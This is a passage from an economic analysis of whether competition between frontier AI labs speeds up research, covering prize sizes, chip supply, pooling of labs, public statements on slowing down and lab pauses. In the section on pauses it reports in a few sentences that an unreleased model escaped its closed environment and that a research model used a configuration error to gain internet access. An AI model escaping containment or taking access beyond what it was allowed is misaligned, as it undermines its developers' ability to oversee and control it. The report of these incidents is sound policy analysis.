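A lab decides how fast to go before anyone knows whether there is a lasting prize. Suppose a temporary lead is worth 4 billion dollars, a permanent one is worth 1 trillion, and getting ahead costs 10 billion. A lab that is sure the lead will be temporary won't spend the money. But if it sees a 0.7 percent chance that the lead will be permanent, the expected prize covers the cost.

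Firms that overestimate the prize can race too fast even when the actual prize would not lead them to. In Loury's two-lab example, firms that capture a third of the discovery's value spend 4 million dollars each, which is the best amount for society. If both wrongly expect to capture all of the value, they spend 12.3 million each. Each firm's true expected profit then falls from 9.3 million to 2.3 million, but the firms find this out only after they have spent the money.

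Some direct evidence suggests that people who run labs take the idea of a lasting prize seriously. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Amodei's remark that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI. He was writing about competition between countries, and called this a possibility rather than a forecast. Whitfill and Wu also cite an interview in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the prospect of an intelligence explosion compelling.

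Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI that designs its own successor as neither achieved nor inevitable, but says it could arrive before most institutions are ready. This shows that the company takes the prospect of AI improving AI seriously, but not that it expects the first lab with such AI to shut out the others.

The labs' spending is weaker evidence, because a company might invest just as much if it expected to share a huge market with several rivals. Separating these motives would require comparing how much a lab would pay to reach a given capability a month before its rival with how much it would pay for both to reach it a month sooner. No lab has published such an estimate.

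### Who gets the benefits and who bears the harm

A lasting prize would make the race too fast for society only if it were large compared with what society gains from having AI sooner. *What Is Generative AI Worth?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and four co-authors, tried to measure what users gain by asking people in online experiments how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. Cunningham and colleagues report that the value to users, minus what they paid, was substantially more than the AI companies' revenue.

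By this measure the companies capture less than half of the value, even before subtracting their costs, which pushes them toward doing too little research. But the experiments measured the value of having chatbots at all, while a race brings the next model forward by perhaps a few weeks. The users who would pay most to keep today's chatbot may gain little from a slightly better one.

The gains to businesses are harder to see. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. A lab could also win a race without producing much for anyone else if its models became far better at AI research and mathematics but only slightly better at most other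 work.

Some harms from AI progress may fall on other people rather than the lab. Cunningham and colleagues list several that could grow if progress is faster. Workers would have less time to find new jobs, governments less time to change their rules, and researchers less time to develop safeguards against AI systems that act against people's wishes.

These harms can change the conclusion. Suppose a new model would bring society $10 billion of benefits a month, of which the lab keeps $2.5 billion. The model might also cause a disaster costing $50 trillion, and another month of safety work would make this slightly less likely.

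| Reduction in the chance of disaster from waiting a month | Society's gain from having the model a month sooner | The lab's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 0.01 percentage points | 5 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 0.015 percentage points | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 0.05 percentage points | −15 billion | 2.5 billion |

In the first two rows, a lab with no rivals has too little reason to hurry, so competition could help. In the last row, the lab already has too much reason to hurry, and competition would make things worse. The risk differs between rows by a few hundredths of a percentage point, and nobody can measure it that precisely. People who agree about how useful AI is can therefore disagree about whether labs gain more or less than society from going faster. As in the planner models, they may also disagree about whose losses to count.

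If the prize were lasting, it might also matter who wins it. In the standard models, one firm's win at another's expense is only a transfer. But if the winner gained lasting power over an economy, a careful winner might be much better for everyone than a careless one. Sytsma deliberately leaves this question out, and says that dominance by one side could be better or worse than continued competition, depending on who achieves it and how they use it.

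This gives labs a motive to hurry besides profit. Suppose each of three labs believes that its own victory would be better for the world than either rival's. At least two of them must be wrong, but all three have a reason to go faster. A planner would count a lab's gain in the race as a benefit only if that lab really was the best one to win.

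## Whether rivalry makes frontier AI research faster

To win, a lab has to turn money into faster research. This is easy in Loury's model, because rivals' spending doesn't affect the price a lab pays for research, and labs learn nothing from each other. Frontier labs, by contrast, buy similar chips from a few suppliers, compete for the same researchers and study each other's models. If they all spent much more, research might speed up only slightly.

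### What more money buys

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that "competition drives progress" in OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. Competition probably does attract money. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Anthropic alone raised 81.3 billion dollars when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But a lab needs chips, memory, electricity, buildings and skilled staff at the same time, and a shortage of any one of them can hold up the rest.

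Suppose three labs each buy 100,000 chips a year, and suppliers can make only 300,000. If one lab alone doubles its budget, it gets 150,000 chips and the others get 75,000 each. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power. On that assumption, and ignoring the chips the labs already own, the first lab's research speeds up by 22 percent and the others' slows by 13 percent. If the others double their budgets too, each lab gets 100,000 chips again at twice the price, and research is no faster than before.

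Higher prices also give suppliers a reason to make more. If a 1 percent higher price brings $\eta$ percent more chips, and the labs together multiply their spending by $m$, the number of chips they get is multiplied by

$$m^{\eta/(1+\eta)}.$$

The table shows what happens when total spending doubles.

| Extra chips when the price rises by 1 percent | Rise in price | Rise in chips bought | Rise in research pace |
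|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 percent | None | None |
| 0.25 percent | 74 percent | 15 percent | 7 percent |
| 1 percent | 41 percent | 41 percent | 19 percent |
| 4 percent | 15 percent | 74 percent | 32 percent |

The lower rows of the table apply when suppliers have had longer to respond. Within a few months, suppliers can do little more than run their existing factories harder, because building chip factories and power stations and training researchers take years. New chips also add to the ones that labs already have. If this year's purchases make up half of the stock, buying 41 percent more chips raises the stock by about 21 percent and the pace of research by about 10 percent. Rivalry today may therefore speed up research several years from now more than it speeds up work on the next model.

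Even if racing doesn't increase the supply of chips, labs can speed up research by taking chips from other uses. This is the only way to speed it up in Gan's model, where computing power grows at the same rate however hard the labs race. Raising the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 25 to 50 percent shortens the model's takeoff period from 22.1 to 18 months. Labs in the model lose nothing by serving fewer customers. Real labs would probably move fewer chips because they need the revenue.

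When labs bid against each other for a fixed supply, the discovery comes only slightly earlier, but society also loses little, because most of the extra money goes to suppliers. A lab's spending is therefore a poor measure of both how fast it is progressing and how much its haste harms society. Suppliers have reason to favor the race. The longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees with calls to slow down, and notes that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company.

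### Three labs or one

Rivalry also divides the chips among labs. If three labs split a fixed stock equally and tell each other nothing, each moves at $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 58 percent, of the pace of a single project with the whole stock. Rivalry would have to triple the stock to make up for this. By the formula above, tripling the supply of chips would take nine times the spending if a 1 percent higher price brings 1 percent more chips, and about four times if it brings 4 percent more.

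But findings leak. Researchers change jobs, labs publish some of their work, and a released model reveals something about how its developer built it. If a fraction $s$ of each lab's findings reaches the other two immediately, and the labs never do the same work twice, each lab's pace relative to the pooled project is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+2s}{3}}.$$

| Share of findings that reaches the other labs | Each lab's pace, relative to a pooled project | Stock of chips needed to match the pooled project |
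|---|---|---|
| None | 58 percent | 3 times as large |
| 25 percent | 71 percent | 2 times as large |
| 50 percent | 82 percent | 1.5 times as large |
| All | 100 percent | No larger |

Nobody knows where frontier labs fall in this table. Rivals have recently matched the leading model within about one to three months. This could mean that findings spread quickly, or that several labs do the same work at the same time, in which case pooling their research would save a lot of effort. Better security could slow research by reducing leaks. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make them harder to steal.

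The calculation changes if research depends on luck, because three labs then get three chances. Suppose a pooled project would take 12 months on average to find a new method, and each of three separate labs is 58 percent as likely as the pooled project to find it at any given moment. If the labs' luck is independent, the first one finds the method after 6.9 months on average. If they all try the same thing and succeed together, they take 20.8 months on average. Splitting the chips is therefore slower on average if there is more than a 37 percent chance that all three labs try the same thing.

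A single project could also find the method in 6.9 months by running three independent teams. So parallel attempts give rivalry an advantage only if a single project would not let its teams choose their own approaches. It might not, since someone has to decide which team gets the chips. But rival labs do not choose their approaches perfectly either, and in Dasgupta and Maskin's model they choose approaches that are too similar. The case for parallel attempts also seems stronger for a rare breakthrough than for the many small improvements that make up most of the work on a new model, because luck tends to average out across them.

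In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson consider pooling on a larger scale and do not know whether it would speed up development overall. Combining all Western computing power would speed it up, but a single project would probably be more bureaucratic, might produce fewer new ideas, and might provoke China to interfere, for example by blockading Taiwan. They also do not think a single project would end all racing, because its teams could still compete with each other.

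A faster American project could make the race with China less intense, since a country with a longer lead has more room to slow down later without falling behind. For example, if American labs needed 24 more months to reach some level of capability and Chinese labs needed 31, the American lead would be seven months. If three equal American labs pooled their chips and worked 1.73 times as fast, they would finish in about 14 months, 17 months ahead of China. But if China also pooled its labs and gained as much speed, it would finish in about 18 months, and the American lead would shrink to four months.

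Forethought also lists ways rivalry can make labs safer. Labs examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and may win customers with safer products. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would put so much power in one place. They stress that they are very unsure. They also think governments could limit racing between several projects by regulating them.

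Pooling affects both how fast a project can go and how fast its managers want it to go. A project with all the chips could match the pace of one of three separate labs while using only a third of its chips for research. If it had no close rival, it might do that and use the rest for customers and safety. Or it might use them all for research, because its managers wanted the benefits sooner or feared China. We can't tell which it would do from the square root alone.

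### What labs have said about slowing down

If labs speed up when their rivals do, they should also be willing to slow down together, and many of their leaders and employees say they are. Amodei said in January 2026 that he would prefer a joint slowdown, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*). In June, Anthropic called for the option to slow or pause frontier development, and its co-founder Jack Clark told CNN that he was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026).

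A month later, 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

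In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that his own company affects other companies' speed, since "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also summarises his September proposals that labs give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States work with China on AI safety while keeping its limits on chip exports.

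We would expect such statements if rivalry makes labs go faster than they would like. But a lab risks nothing by saying that it would slow down if everyone else did, as long as somebody refuses. Labs may also want a joint slowdown for profit rather than because they fear a disaster, and they would sign the same statement either way. UA.News cites the journalist Reed Albergotti's argument that each new model costs far more than the last, so a slower pace would make it easier for investors to see how labs will become profitable.

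The lack of an agreement is not good evidence that labs secretly want to race, either. According to the same article, regulators might treat competitors that agree to slow down as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

### What labs have done on their own

Launch dates can show that labs react to each other, but they are weak evidence about whether rivalry speeds up research. When a lab brings forward a launch because a rival has released something, it has usually trained the model already. The public gets the model sooner, perhaps with less testing, but the lab has not learned anything faster. Starting the next training run earlier would matter more, but outsiders rarely know when a run starts.

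Pauses are better evidence because a company has to give something up to make them. In August, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The company used teams of AI agents to test its defences, fixed the flaws they found and restarted training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). By OpenAI's count, the pause lasted 11 days (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*).

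OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later said this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

So rivalry does not make every lab work at full speed all the time. But a lab has its own reasons to fear an accident, and these pauses may be the cases where the danger was too obvious to ignore. Suppose an 11-day pause costs a lab 300 million dollars when it has rivals, but only 50 million when it has none. If pausing would save the lab an expected 400 million in accident costs, it pauses either way. If pausing would save only 200 million, it pauses only when it has no rivals. Outsiders who see labs pause despite rivalry cannot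 tell how many other pauses rivalry prevented.

### From October to December 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that the company wanted better security for the model and better control over its behaviour, and that no accident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage.

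UA.News reports that Anthropic continued its research with smaller experiments, which would make up for only part of the delay. The company had also moved dozens of engineers from capability research to work such as safety and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. If skilled staff are scarcer than chips, those moves could slow its research more than postponing the training run does, even though they save no money.

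Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which society could relax as safety improved. But eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, there were no new laws or real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

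It is hard to tell whether the other labs slowed down in response. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source. Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November. These releases provide little evidence of how labs responded, because they all came before Amodei's announcement. If labs started to slow down in the autumn, the effect on releases might not appear until well into 2027.

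If one lab slows down and the others carry on as before, the frontier is barely delayed. Suppose Anthropic is on schedule to reach some level of capability on 1 June and OpenAI on 22 June. If Anthropic falls six weeks behind, the world gets that capability from OpenAI, only three weeks late. The delay is longer if OpenAI feels less pressure and slows down, and shorter if it sees a chance to take the lead and speeds up.

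Tech Trenches doubts that anyone can learn much from the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts, but it accepts that Anthropic postponed something. In a document dated 26 October, the company had told investors that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose on the day the essay came out, but this doesn't show that investors thought the delay would cost the company nothing. Investors could have read about the delay five weeks earlier, and a change to a stock index forced some funds to buy the shares that day.

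Rivalry between countries limits what a slowdown at home can achieve. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a full pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Both think China affects how fast American labs should go, so rivalry with China might still influence the labs' pace even if they stopped competing with each other.

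### How to measure the effect of rivalry

All of this evidence comes from labs that have rivals, so it doesn't show how fast those labs would progress without them. To measure that, researchers would need a case where rivalry changed but a lab's chips, money, ideas and fears did not.

An unexpected halt at one lab comes closest to a test of whether rivalry speeds up research. OpenAI's September pause began with a configuration error rather than a decision about its competitors. A researcher could compare how much computing power other labs used for capability research before, during and after the pause. But those labs also learned from the error that their own models might escape, so they may have slowed down out of caution. And if a lab that halts its training rents out its chips, its rivals may speed up simply because they can get more chips.

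The effect would also be small. If another lab had cut its research computing by 10 percent for those 11 days, its pace would have fallen by about 5 percent, delaying its next model by about half a day. Nobody could detect that delay from release dates, which vary by weeks for other reasons. Researchers would need the labs' own records of computer use.

Researchers could also compare projects within the same lab, much as Hill and Stein compared proteins. If a lab speeds up work on coding when a rival announces a better coding model, but does not speed up work on a product that nobody else sells, the difference is probably a response to the rival. This would not show that research as a whole got faster, because the lab may have moved staff and chips from the second project to the first.

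Better records are possible. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, who could record the planned start date of each training run before news from a rival changes it. OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. But according to UA.News, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs calculate perplexity differently. Outsiders could therefore follow one lab's progress more easily than they could compare two labs.

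A law that slowed every lab would not isolate the effect of rivalry either, because it would change what labs are allowed to do as well as what they want to do. It might also change which labs are in the race. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that Amodei's proposals would impose fixed costs that only big labs can absorb, as quoted in Ya Libnan.

Even a perfect measurement of how labs respond to one rival's pause would miss the effects of past rivalry. Without competing labs, investors might have invested less and suppliers built fewer chip factories. Or one successful lab might have raised nearly as much money and wasted less of it on duplicate work. To compare these possibilities, economists would need a simulation like Goettler and Gordon's model of processor makers.
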